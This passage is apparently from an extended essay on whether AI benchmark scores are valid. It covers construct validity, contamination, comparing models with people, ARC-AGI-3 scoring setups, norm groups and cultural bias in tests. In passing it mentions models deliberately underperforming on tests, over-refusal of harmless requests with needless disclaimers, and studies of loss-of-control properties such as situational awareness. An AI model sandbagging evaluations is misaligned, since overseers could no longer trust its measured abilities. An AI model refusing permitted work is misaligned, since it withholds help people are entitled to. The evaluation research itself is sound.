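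A profile of this kind does not determine whether a system is AGI, because someone would still have to choose which tasks the system must be able to do and how reliably.

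## Construct validity and what benchmark scores mean

A profile of scores is useful only if its labels are accurate. When a model gets high marks for "reasoning", people expect it to handle problems that were not on the test. Psychologists have disagreed since the 1950s about what evidence establishes construct validity, meaning that a score measures the named ability. Their answers lead to different conclusions about the common claim that a model's high score on a mathematics benchmark shows that it reasons well.

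### The charge of circularity

In 1923 the American psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that "intelligence is what the tests test". If this is a definition, no intelligence test can be wrong, and a high score means only that the test-taker did well on the test.

Critics of IQ testing call it circular because psychologists check new intelligence tests against older ones. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think Boring himself was worried about an earlier step, when psychologists set aside most of what people ordinarily mean by intelligence and kept the part that tests could measure.

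IQ scores also predict school results and, less strongly, job performance. This evidence avoids the circularity, but it proves only that the tests measure something useful. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that few AI benchmarks, if any, have been validated this way. A researcher who checks a new reasoning benchmark against an old one may be comparing two faulty tests.

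Another answer is to accept the definition and claim less. "Mathematical reasoning" could be a name for the score on certain tests, just as g can be shorthand for the correlations between test scores. This is consistent, but saying that a model reasons well would then mean only that it scores high on those tests, and nobody could use that to predict how the model will do on anything else.

### Three accounts of validity

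Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three ways of making the stronger claim.

The oldest account of construct validity comes from a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. A construct is an attribute, such as reasoning or anxiety, that nobody can observe directly. In their view, it gets its meaning from a network of predicted relations, which they called a nomological network. Reasoning, for example, should help people continue number series, judge logical arguments and plan several steps ahead. It should correlate with working memory and only weakly, if at all, with emotional intelligence. A reasoning test is valid to the extent that its scores follow these predictions. The definition is circular in a sense, since each construct depends on others, but it makes many predictions, any of which could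 fail.

When a prediction fails, either the test or the theory could be wrong. For example, GPT-5 did much better on the reasoning tests in *A Definition of AGI* than on the working memory tests, although the two abilities are correlated in people. The working memory tests may be poor because they depend so much on sight and hearing, or reasoning may depend less on working memory in machines than it does in people. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is much less mature than psychological testing.

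Starting in 1989, Samuel Messick and later Michael Kane argued that validity belongs to a particular interpretation and use of a test's scores, not to the test itself. An arithmetic test might be a good way to place children in classes but a bad way to hire accountants. Kane asks test users to write out every step from the score to the decision and support each one with evidence, with more evidence for more ambitious steps. Critics object that this approach makes validity too broad, because it includes even the ethics of using a test. Freiesleben adds that it gives little help with working out what reasoning is.

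In 2004, Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden proposed a simple but demanding account of validity. They argued that a test measures an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores, as differences in temperature cause differences in thermometer readings. Borsboom wrote that correlations "are not enough, no matter what their size".

Freiesleben considers this causal standard too demanding for language models, because it is unclear what it would mean for reasoning to exist inside one. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of models, have found mechanisms for narrow things such as addition or the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge, but not for anything as broad as reasoning. The causal claim is therefore unproven, though that is a weaker reason to drop the standard. Researchers can alter a model's internal workings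 and test it again, which they can rarely do with a person, so the standard may eventually be easier to apply to machines than to people.

The three accounts ask for different evidence that a model with a high mathematics score reasons well:

| Account | Evidence needed | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Network of relations (Cronbach and Meehl) | Mathematics scores closely follow scores on logic and planning, and follow scores for factual knowledge less closely | Mathematics scores follow knowledge just as closely |
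| Interpretation and use (Messick, Kane) | Support for each step, from these questions to new ones, to other subjects and to the intended job | The model does well on the benchmark but badly at the job |
| Cause (Borsboom and colleagues) | A mechanism for reasoning inside the model, and proof that changing it changes the scores | The scores come from remembered answers |

A model that had memorised the answers would fail all three standards. The accounts differ on a model that solves new problems by some unfamiliar process. Cronbach and Meehl's account allows us to say that it reasons if its scores relate to other scores as the theory predicts. Under Borsboom's, the question stays open until someone understands the process. Under Kane's, whether the model reasons may not matter to a company that only needs correct calculations.

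### What benchmark designers report

In 2021, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues argued that claims about broad abilities routinely went further than the particular tasks in an AI benchmark could justify, and that benchmark designers often failed to specify what they meant to measure.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how common such problems were. They searched 46,114 papers from leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024 and found 445 that introduced a suitable language-model benchmark. Twenty-nine experts then answered the same set of questions about each paper.

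| Feature of the benchmark | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Includes some evidence or argument for its validity | 53.4% |
| Reuses data from existing benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Compares results with a similar benchmark | 35.2% |
| Compares results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Uses statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

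Among the benchmarks with a definition, 47.8% used a contested one, so only about two in five of all the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. When a definition is contested, two benchmarks with the same name may measure different things. This isn't always a fault, since people have real disagreements about concepts such as harmlessness.

The counts are approximate, because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately (.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. The 53.4% figure is generous, because it includes papers that only argued their tasks were realistic.

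Reusing data can introduce unintended problems. The AIME, an American mathematics contest, bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues warn that a benchmark built from these questions would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

Bean and colleagues' most detailed example is the school arithmetic benchmark GSM8K. Its creators presented it as a probe of informal reasoning, but a model can get a word problem wrong because it misreads the story, makes a logical mistake or miscalculates. The creators also gave their own model a calculator, which other testers might not do. Bean and colleagues suggest letting models answer with an expression such as 3 × (12 − 4) and having the scoring program calculate the result. They conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of solving school mathematics problems, but that treating it as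 a test of logical reasoning requires further argument.

Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues published a framework in 2025 for finding out which further arguments a claim needs. They start from the claim, not the benchmark, and distinguish five kinds of validity:

- **Content validity** is whether the test covers all the important parts of the ability.
- **Criterion validity** is whether its scores agree with an established standard.
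- **Construct validity**, in their narrower sense, is whether it really measures the intended ability.
- **External validity** is whether the result holds in other settings.
- **Consequential validity** is whether the evaluation takes account of the effects of using the scores.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies the framework to properties such as situational awareness, an AI's knowledge of its own circumstances. It leaves out criterion validity because these properties have no established standard. Most new or abstract abilities have the same problem, and they are also where a trustworthy standard would be most useful.

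### Contamination

Contamination happens when a model's training data includes a benchmark's questions or answers. The model may then reproduce memorized answers instead of working them out.

Suppose that the answers to 30 of a benchmark's 100 questions leak, and that two models can solve 60% and 90% of such questions without having seen the answers. If both memorise the leaked answers, they score 72 and 93, so their order stays the same but the gap shrinks from 30 points to 21. If instead 80 answers leaked and only the weaker model memorised them, it would score 92 and overtake the stronger model, which would score 90.

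Contamination can occur even when developers act in good faith. Training data may contain a benchmark's exact questions, parts of the answers or closely related material. Developers also keep the training methods that raise scores on popular benchmarks, so the methods gradually become tailored to those benchmarks. Bean and colleagues count this as contamination too, even though no question has leaked. Established IQ tests are also vulnerable, because their questions may appear in the training data.

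The usual check for contamination is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether scores fall. Models did significantly worse on a new set of problems similar to GSM8K, which Bean and colleagues consider a likely sign of contamination. The drop doesn't prove contamination, because part of it could come from fragile problem-solving. Models sometimes do worse after a trivial change, such as different names in an arithmetic problem. Either way, the original scores overstated what the models could do.

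Kearns suggests that using many benchmarks can compensate for the flaws of each, since errors in separate measurements tend to average out. That works for independent errors, such as a few mislabelled answers. Errors from contamination are often not independent, because one large copy of the web may contain dozens of benchmarks. Checks based on correlations can also miss contamination, because if every model has memorised the same answers, the models' ranking barely changes and the correlations between benchmarks look normal.

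Designers can better protect a benchmark by keeping some questions secret or having a program generate new ones. They can also add a canary string, a unique piece of text that makes the benchmark easier to find and remove from training data.

### Whether different labels measure different abilities

In Cronbach and Meehl's account, scores on tests of the same ability should correlate (convergent validity), and scores on tests of different abilities should correlate less (discriminant validity). In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske warned that a shared test method can also make scores correlate. Scores on two multiple-choice tests, for example, may correlate because some people are good at multiple choice, whatever the subject.

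Desai and colleagues looked for all three patterns by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They then excluded eight benchmarks because of technical problems or because the models' scores were too similar. Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks failed the discriminant test because models' rankings on a reasoning benchmark often matched their rankings on a knowledge benchmark about as well as their rankings on another reasoning benchmark.

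Predictions of individual answers showed the same thing. The researchers took pairs of benchmarks and predicted which questions each model would get right, first assuming one ability for both benchmarks and then a separate ability for each. Assuming separate abilities improved predictive accuracy (AUROC) by only .011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, and by .016 for two reasoning benchmarks. Separating reasoning from knowledge therefore helped no more than separating two reasoning tests.

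The method can detect when benchmarks measure different abilities. Refusal benchmarks reward models for turning down harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks penalise them for turning down harmless ones. Modelling these as separate abilities improved the AUROC by .062.

Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a format (such as multiple choice) predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a subject did. BBQ, a test of social bias that many companies report, also seems to be mislabelled, because accuracy on it correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one question, a woman and a man often go to the gym together, and the model must say which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model might choose the man because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

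These results undermine the labels, but they do not prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same in language models. Developers usually improve both together, and Desai and colleagues did not remove the general factor before comparing benchmarks. Epoch AI's figures show slightly more separation, with benchmarks correlating somewhat more strongly within categories than across them. Even so, a high score on a reasoning benchmark is nearly as good a sign of extensive knowledge as of good reasoning.

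Kearns tried to extract better-defined abilities from the scores. Ordinary factor analysis allows for measurement error but ignores the size of the models. The method of Ruan and colleagues takes account of scale, but extracts principal components, which leave no room for errors specific to one benchmark. Kearns's "structured capabilities model" combines the two ideas:

capability = w × log(model size) + other differences between models

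score = sum of (loading × capability) + error

The weight w measures how strongly size affects a capability, and a loading measures how much a test depends on that capability. Kearns also rescaled the scores to account for lucky guesses and for the way they level off near the top. He fitted five capabilities to the 4,395 models described earlier, using their results on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles.

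To test the method, Kearns left out one task at a time and estimated the capabilities from the other 18. He used the weakest 80% of results to model how the left-out task depended on those capabilities, then predicted the strongest 20%. The method's average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for model size alone. Its advantage over principal components was not statistically significant (p = .64), and about 70% of that advantage came from a single task about the timing of events.

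Including model size in the statistical model improved two measures that weigh accuracy against complexity, but worsened the measures of absolute fit. This suggests that size affects some tasks in ways the five capabilities do not capture.

Kearns's results do not establish his conclusion that the general factor in earlier studies was a stand-in for model size. The largest factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared in the simplest analysis and 41% in the final model. But it also accounted for 41% when Kearns rescaled the scores and left size out, so the rescaling, not the information about size, reduced the factor's share.

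The capabilities are also hard to name, because the largest one affects such different tasks as counting objects, reading tables and recommending films. Kearns calls his estimates construct valid only as far as these puzzles can show. That limit is fair, since all 19 tasks are multiple choice and nothing in the study connects the capabilities to performance outside the benchmark.

### When two sound inferences do not join

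Even when a benchmark score is valid, getting from it to a practical decision usually takes several steps of inference. A law firm might reason that a model scores high on legal questions, so a research tool built on it will write good drafts, and lawyers will catch the remaining mistakes. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) argues that good evidence for each step does not guarantee good evidence for the whole chain.

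In one of his invented examples, two studies are accurate, but a fifth of a legal research tool's memos still have a serious defect after lawyers review them. One study found that a model correctly answers 90% of legal questions when given the relevant texts. The other found that lawyers who review the tool's drafts catch 99% of made-up citations. Neither study measured how often the tool fails to find a crucial case, which happens in 20% of requests. The benchmark supplied the texts, so it didn't test the search, and the lawyers were looking for false citations, not missing ones.

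Reynolds recommends writing down five things for each study: the system tested, the kinds of case, the conditions, the outcome measured and the period. If any of these differs between the end of one step and the start of the next, the connection needs evidence. Here the system changed from a model to a search tool, and the outcome changed from correct answers to genuine citations.

A chain can fail even when all five match. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D whether its draft has a defect, and Z whether the final memo has one. The chance of a defective final memo is:

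P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D, B) × P(D | B)

The sum covers drafts with and without defects. A study of review usually estimates P(Z | D), the chance that a defect survives, averaged over all the systems. That is a safe substitute only if the benchmark score makes no difference to how well review works. Suppose two systems each write 100 drafts:

| | High-scoring system | Low-scoring system |
|---|---|---|
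| Defective drafts | 10, mostly missing cases | 30, all made-up citations |
| Defects caught by lawyers | 6 | 30 |
| Defects expected to remain, at the average catch rate of 90% | 1 | 3 |
| Defects that actually remain | 4 | 0 |

The benchmark correctly predicts which system writes better drafts, and the lawyers catch 90% of defects overall. But the system with the better score produces worse final memos because its mistakes are harder to see.

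Something similar to the first example has happened with real products. Reynolds cites a 2025 evaluation of legal research tools by Magesh and colleagues. Sellers had advertised the tools as free of hallucinations because they drew on trusted legal databases. Tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on more than 17% of queries, and the Thomson Reuters tool gave incomplete answers to more than 60%.

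A firm can avoid the chain by testing the finished product on the firm's own work. In Reynolds's main example, again with invented results, an employment-law group in Ontario tries a research tool on 200 past requests about termination clauses and 200 about notice periods. Lawyers review the memos and find a serious defect in one from the first group and 18 from the second. With a tolerance of 3%, the firm can approve the tool for termination clauses but not for notice periods. It still can't tell whether the benchmark was a good guide, because it tested only one product and doesn't know whether products with higher benchmark scores would have done better.

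Reynolds accepts that Kane's account already requires support for every step. He adds a procedure for checking the connections between steps, which are easy to overlook when a developer runs one study and a customer runs the other.

### Prediction without an agreed construct

A practical reply is that nobody needs to agree on what reasoning is if the scores predict something useful. A company that wants a model to fill in tax forms can use the scores if models with higher scores make fewer mistakes on those forms, whatever the scores measure. Reynolds agrees that a score can predict a specific outcome without measuring any single ability, and much of the case for IQ tests rests on the same argument.

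The reply works only if someone has checked the prediction against the outcome itself, because tests can agree with one another without predicting behaviour. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models standard human tests of sexism, racism and morality, and the scores correlated with one another much as theory predicts. They then had the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and advise on moral dilemmas. None of the tests predicted the matching behaviour, and for sexism and racism, models with worse test scores tended to behave better. Although these tests did not measure ability, studies that use benchmark scores to predict only other benchmark scores, such as Zeng and Papailiopoulos's, also leave the outcome itself unchecked.

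Like the correlations between benchmarks, a link between scores and mistakes on tax forms may not hold for a new kind of model, or for one trained specifically to raise the score. Deciding whether to trust the link requires some idea of why it held before, and therefore of what the test measures. Deciding whether a score means the same thing for a machine as for a person also requires some idea of what the test measures.

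Finally, some claims have no outcome to check. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives detecting diabetic eye disease in a photograph as an example of a clearly specified target, and an eye doctor can confirm whether a program did this correctly. No comparable check exists for the claim that a system has general intelligence, or that it could cause a kind of disaster that has never happened. This matters when a law relies on a score to support such a claim. Predictive success on other tasks is indirect evidence for these claims, and its weight depends on a theory of how those tasks relate to the ability in question.

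## Comparing machines with people on the same test

A claim that a model has reached human level compares two very different kinds of test-taker. The comparison supports a conclusion about ability only if the same score means the same thing for both. Psychologists have a similar problem when they compare people who differ in language, age or schooling, and they call the formal condition for a fair comparison measurement invariance.

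### Measurement invariance

A test has measurement invariance if test-takers of equal ability have the same distribution of scores whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, use a definition by the psychometrician William Meredith:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the score, ξ is the ability behind it, g is the group and F is the distribution of scores. Once we know a test-taker's ability, knowing their group should not change the scores we expect. Groups can still differ in average ability, so a gap between their average scores does not by itself violate the condition.

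When a single question violates it, psychologists call this differential item functioning. Suppose some people and some models all got 15 out of 20 questions right on a science test, and then answered two more:

| Share answering correctly | Question with a diagram | Question about an obscure fact |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 30% |
| Models | 40% | 70% |

Both questions function differently for the two groups, but the differences cancel out, so each group gets an average of 1.1 of the two questions right. With two diagram questions, people would lead by 1.6 to 0.8, and with two questions about obscure facts, models would lead by 1.4 to 0.6. Which group scores higher therefore depends on the mix of questions.

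This kind of analysis matches test-takers by their scores on the other questions, so it can only find questions that are unusually hard for one group compared with the rest of the test. If a model had memorised every answer, no single question would stand out, and the model would appear to have high ability.

### What each comparison requires

The claim that a model has human-level reasoning requires invariance between people and models. Ranking one model above another requires invariance only among models, so it doesn't matter whether people find the same questions hard. Some comparisons require neither kind of invariance. For example, an insurer can count how many claim forms its staff and a model each fill in correctly.

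Invariance can fail even among models. Sühr and colleagues point out that the MMLU exam has 1,763 questions on law and only 303 on chemistry. Extra training in law would therefore raise a model's total score much more than extra training in chemistry, though neither would make the model more intelligent in general.

In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) compared model families at matched levels of ability, with Meta's Llama models as the reference group. They found moderate or large differential functioning in 43% of MMLU questions for the Mixtral family, 45% for Solar and 30% for Yi. Their sample of 1,000 models included only 50 combinations of base family and size, so the quirks of a few base models may explain some of the differential functioning.

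Differences in opposite directions can also cancel out over 14,042 questions. Sühr and colleagues accept that models often keep the same ranking on a rebuilt version of a test, even when their scores change, provided they were trained on the same data. A failure of invariance among models is therefore a better reason to ignore a one-point gap on a leaderboard than a thirty-point one.

### Evidence from questionnaires

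Much of the evidence on invariance between people and models comes from personality questionnaires. Sühr and colleagues liken giving a language model such a questionnaire to strapping a heart monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. They argue that researchers should stop using human tests on AI and develop tests specifically for it.

Sühr and colleagues give the example of a questionnaire item about being inventive. Among 470 people, a general trait of open-mindedness accounted for 36% of the variance in answers to it, compared with about 6% in 100 runs of GPT-4. However, the human figure describes differences between people, while the GPT-4 figure describes random variation in one model's answers. Researchers study the structure of human personality by testing many people, not by testing one person 100 times, and Sühr and colleagues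 acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable.

Response bias, such as a habit of agreeing with everything, affects language models' questionnaire answers much more than people's. People who agree that they are talkative usually disagree that they are quiet, so their scores on oppositely worded items have a strong negative correlation, between −.69 and −.82. *GYROval* (2026) cites research in which the same correlations for language models were positive, at .61 to .81. Response bias explained 81% to 90% of the variance in the models' answers, compared with 9% to 16% in people's.

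A test written for machines may not reflect how they behave. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unnecessary disclaimers. The models' answers were consistent and formed five stable factors, but their average correlation with 151 people's ratings of the models' behavior was only .09.

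These failures do not show that ability tests fail too. A habit of agreeing can change scores on a questionnaire, which asks test-takers to describe themselves and has no right answers, but it does not help them solve arithmetic problems.

### Evidence from ability tests

Someone who gets 12 out of 22 questions right will usually have answered most of the 12 easiest correctly. In *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses*, Strugatski and Alexandron (2024) measured how far students and chatbots departed from this pattern on a school chemistry test and a university entrance exam. Three chatbots departed significantly more than students did and also differed from one another.

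In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues ran six chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 20 times each on the same two tests. For each question, they checked whether chatbots and students with similar scores on the rest of the test were equally likely to answer correctly.

Ten of the 22 chemistry questions functioned differently for chatbots and students. Six were harder for the chatbots and four were harder for the students. On the entrance exam, 10 of the 40 questions functioned differently. When the researchers replaced the chatbots with random groups of students 50 times, the method produced no false alarms on the entrance exam. It produced some on the chemistry test, mostly on three unreliable questions, one of which was among the ten chemistry questions that had functioned differently.

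The success rates in the chemistry study show how much the mix of questions matters:

| Chemistry questions counted | Students | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| All 22 | 71% | 76% |
| Without the six harder for chatbots | 66% | 86% |
| Without the four harder for students | 77% | 73% |

Leaving out a handful of questions can turn a small lead for the chatbots into a large one, or put the students ahead. The chatbots tended to struggle with diagrams and subtle wording, but did well on questions designed to expose students' common misconceptions. On a calculation involving gas volumes, 78% of students and 36% of chatbot runs were correct. On another, which followed a solution through several changes in concentration, 43% of students and 92% of chatbot runs were correct.

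A second, simpler method in the paper gives the opposite direction for all 20 questions flagged on the two tests. The paper probably swaps the labels for that method, since the chemistry success rates match the directions given here.

The study's sample is only six independent chatbots, because repeated runs of the same chatbot do not add to it. The study also combines older and newer versions with very different scores, and the newer versions' training data may have included the test questions. The specific weaknesses it found may therefore not apply to the models of late 2026.

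Other tests show that different things make questions hard for people and for models. On the GRE, an American exam for graduate school applicants, people do worse on questions officially rated harder, but *From Test-taking to Cognitive Scaffolding* (2025) found no clear decline for models. In *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025), models did much worse on Japanese quiz questions whose answers had no Wikipedia entry, while people's results hardly changed.

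Translation can cause the same problem. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 got a physics question wrong in 97% of attempts, although 87% of first-year students answered it correctly. The researchers traced the mistake to the wording of the English translation. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared translated benchmarks with the English versions and found that difficulty for models changed significantly on an average of 48% of questions in a mathematics benchmark and 32% in MMLU.

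Questions that are harder for people still tend to be harder for models. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that models can preserve much of the human order from easy to hard, though how much varies between tests, and that they reproduce absolute difficulty poorly. Equal total scores are therefore weak evidence of equal ability, while a large gap across many kinds of question is much better evidence of a difference.

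### People and models on one scale

Researchers who added human scores to the Epoch Capabilities Index in 2026 ran into this problem on a larger scale. Most people score almost perfectly on the ARC-AGI puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. An index that gives each test-taker one ability and each benchmark one difficulty cannot reproduce both patterns. The researchers therefore left eight benchmarks that people find easy out of the single-scale version, which removed some of the best evidence of what models lack.

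A version from September 2026 instead gives every test-taker four abilities. It includes nine human groups, from the average person to committees of experts, and its data predate GPT-6 Astra:

| Axis | Typical tests | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles | Probably above the average person, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level science, advanced mathematics | Probably above every human group |
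| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks on a computer | About level with a skilled generalist |
| Older question answering | Reading and common-sense tests from before 2025 | Unknown, because the best models have not taken them |

No single point on a shared scale marks human level in these results, because a model can be far above experts on one axis and below them on another. The models' lead in science also reflects breadth of knowledge more than the ability to do research, since experts tend to know one field well while the tests cover many.

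Using four axes removes the most obvious failures of invariance, but the index still assumes that a person and a model with the same four abilities would do equally well on every benchmark. This assumption can't be tested properly because only 6% of the possible scores exist. The researchers also had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that new models usually improve on their predecessors.

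Even then, four of the ten runs of the statistical model placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best AI models were still below the average person on fluid intelligence. The positions of the best AI models hardly changed, so the index is more reliable for comparing those models with one another than with people.

### Test conditions and tools

People and models can answer the same questions under very different conditions. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. GPT-6 Astra, the model behind September's claims that AGI had arrived, scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on it, depending on the software that connected the model to the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at different reasoning settings, which control how much the model thinks:

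| Reasoning setting | Standard setup | Setup that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the standard setup, Astra could keep only the notes it wrote. The other setup preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long histories instead of cutting them off. Astra did almost equally well at every setting there, so most of the failures in the standard setup seem to come from lost information.

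The higher score is better for comparing Astra with people, because people remember what they were thinking between moves. It is also closer to how the product performs for customers. The lower score is better for comparing models from different companies, because they all get the same simple interface. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, now reports both, although it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup.

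OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure. It had already argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the standard setup hid its models' abilities. It reported there that the same two changes raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support OpenAI's argument.

Even the higher score is easy to misinterpret, because 100% does not represent the average person. The score compares the number of actions an AI takes on each level with a human baseline. *Schema* (2026) explains that the penalty for extra actions is quadratic, so an AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns a quarter of the credit for that level.

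*VISTA* (2026) reports that the organisers had ten people try each game and kept it if at least two finished every level. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among those who completed it, so people who failed do not count. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. Astra scored 62.7% on a different set of games, but that may well be above the human average for those games too.

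Comparing a model with people is harder when the model can use tools. In a third setup, Astra could run its own code, and it wrote maze solvers and other programs for individual games. The human participants had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats Astra's result in this setup as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

Burnell and colleagues recommend testing an AI system as a whole, including any built-in tools, because customers use it that way and outsiders often can't separate its parts. They acknowledge that this is like calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator, and they recommend giving people the same tools as the AI.

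That is fair for a calculator but less so for a code interpreter, which is useless to someone who cannot program. Identical conditions can also make different demands on people and models. ARC-AGI-3 shows people a visual game but gives models each frame as text. People had at most 30 minutes per game and received about $13 for each attempt, while Astra's best run cost about $340 per game. A useful report of a human-level score would therefore specify the tools, time and money each side had.

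### Effort

Comparisons of ability usually assume that test-takers try their best, but people often don't. A 2011 meta-analysis led by the psychologist Angela Duckworth found that offering rewards raised IQ scores by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, or almost 10 points. Later experiments by Timothy Bates and Gilles Gignac found much smaller effects in healthy adults, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Low effort probably matters most when little depends on the result, as in most studies that collect human scores for AI benchmarks.

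The human results on ARC-AGI-3 may partly measure patience, because many participants apparently gave up early. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), unsuccessful attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes and successful ones 8.1, although people could spend at least 20 minutes on a game. Participants received $115 for a session and only $5 more for each game they completed.

Models can also score below their ability because of a poor prompt, a low reasoning setting or deliberate underperformance, so a low score is weaker evidence of inability than it seems.

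### Choosing the norm group

The meaning of "human-level" also depends on which humans set the standard. *A Definition of AGI* uses a well-educated adult, and "Levels of AGI" uses adults with the relevant skill. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They want to include a wide range of people and still measure abilities that usually depend on formal education.

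Suppose a system scores 60 on a test, and that scores in each group follow a bell curve. With these invented averages and standard deviations, the same score gives four different percentiles:

| Norm group | Average | Standard deviation | Percentile of a score of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 50 | 10 | 84th |
| Adults with upper secondary education | 53 | 9.5 | 77th |
| University graduates | 57 | 9 | 63rd |
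| Adults skilled at the task | 65 | 8 | 27th |

The system is well above the average for all adults but would not reach the "competent" level in "Levels of AGI", which starts at the 50th percentile of skilled adults. The gap between comparison groups can be even larger on real tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option science questions, skilled people from outside the field score about 22%, slightly worse than guessing. Experts score about 81%, so a model that scored 50% would be far above the non-experts but far below the experts.

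Many human samples are also too small to support precise percentiles. The human score for Baby Vision, a test of visual skills, comes from 16 adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Each of them accounts for more than six percentile points.

The right norm group depends on the purpose of the comparison. A company deciding whether to replace its translators with an AI system should compare the system with professional translators, because most adults cannot translate. A general sample is better for claims about the range of ordinary people's abilities. A claim that AI has reached human level is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the norm group.

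## Cultural bias and value judgments in tests

Like a norm group, the questions on a test come from a particular time and place. Critics have called IQ tests biased for most of their history, but they have meant at least four different things by it:

- some groups score lower on average than others
- some questions favour people from one culture
- the same score predicts different results for different groups
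- schools and governments use the scores in harmful ways

Each charge needs its own evidence, and a test can have one of these faults without the others.

### Unequal group averages

Around 1980, White Americans averaged about 100 on IQ tests and Black Americans about 85. Arthur Jensen's *Bias in Mental Testing* (1980) argued that such a gap does not prove that a test is biased. If children in one town are shorter than those in the next because they have less to eat, a tape measure still records the difference accurately.

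In a review of the book for The New York Review of Books, Stephen Jay Gould accepted Jensen's technical findings but thought they missed the point, because most people call a test biased when low scores come from poor schooling and upbringing. A technically accurate test would still reflect those disadvantages.

Jensen had also suggested in 1969 that genes partly explained the gap, citing the high heritability of IQ among White people. Gould replied that heritability within a group does not explain a difference between groups. Height, for example, can be more than 90% heritable among people who are all short because of malnutrition. A strong consensus of scientists now rejects the genetic explanation.

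Some psychologists have argued that part of the gap comes from stereotype threat, in which people do worse on a test when they fear confirming a stereotype about their group. In 1995 Claude Steele and Joshua Aronson gave difficult verbal questions to Black and White students at Stanford. After adjusting for the students' earlier scores on the SAT, a college admissions test, they found that Black students did worse when told that the questions measured ability. Because the adjustment had already removed the difference in earlier scores, the experiment did not show that the gap disappears without the threat, although many people took it to show this.

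Later evidence for stereotype threat is weaker. In 2018 Paulette Flore and colleagues tested more than 2,000 Dutch secondary school students, using an analysis plan fixed in advance, and found no effect on girls' mathematics scores. In a 2019 meta-analysis, Oren Shewach, Paul Sackett and Sander Quint estimated an effect of 0.14 standard deviations, or about 2 IQ points, in conditions like those of a real exam. They also found signs that studies showing little or no effect had gone unpublished. Stereotype threat may therefore lower some scores slightly, but it cannot explain most of a 15-point gap.

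This charge does not apply to comparisons between models. Nobody wrongs a model by giving it a test on which it does badly, and a difference in scores between two companies' models may be what the test is meant to measure.

### Questions that favour one culture

In the early 1930s the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria interviewed villagers in Uzbekistan, many of whom had never been to school. He told them that all bears in the far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there were. Some replied that they couldn't say, because they had never been there. He also showed them a hammer, a saw, a hatchet and a log, and asked which did not belong. Most test designers would expect the log, since the others are tools. Many villagers refused to leave it out, saying the tools were useless without wood. People with even a little schooling usually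 gave the expected answers.

These answers may reflect a different idea of what the question is for rather than an inability to reason. The psychologist Joseph Glick described a similar result among Kpelle farmers in Liberia. They sorted objects by use, putting a knife with an orange, and said a wise man would do it that way. When the researcher asked how a fool would do it, they sorted the objects into tools and foods.

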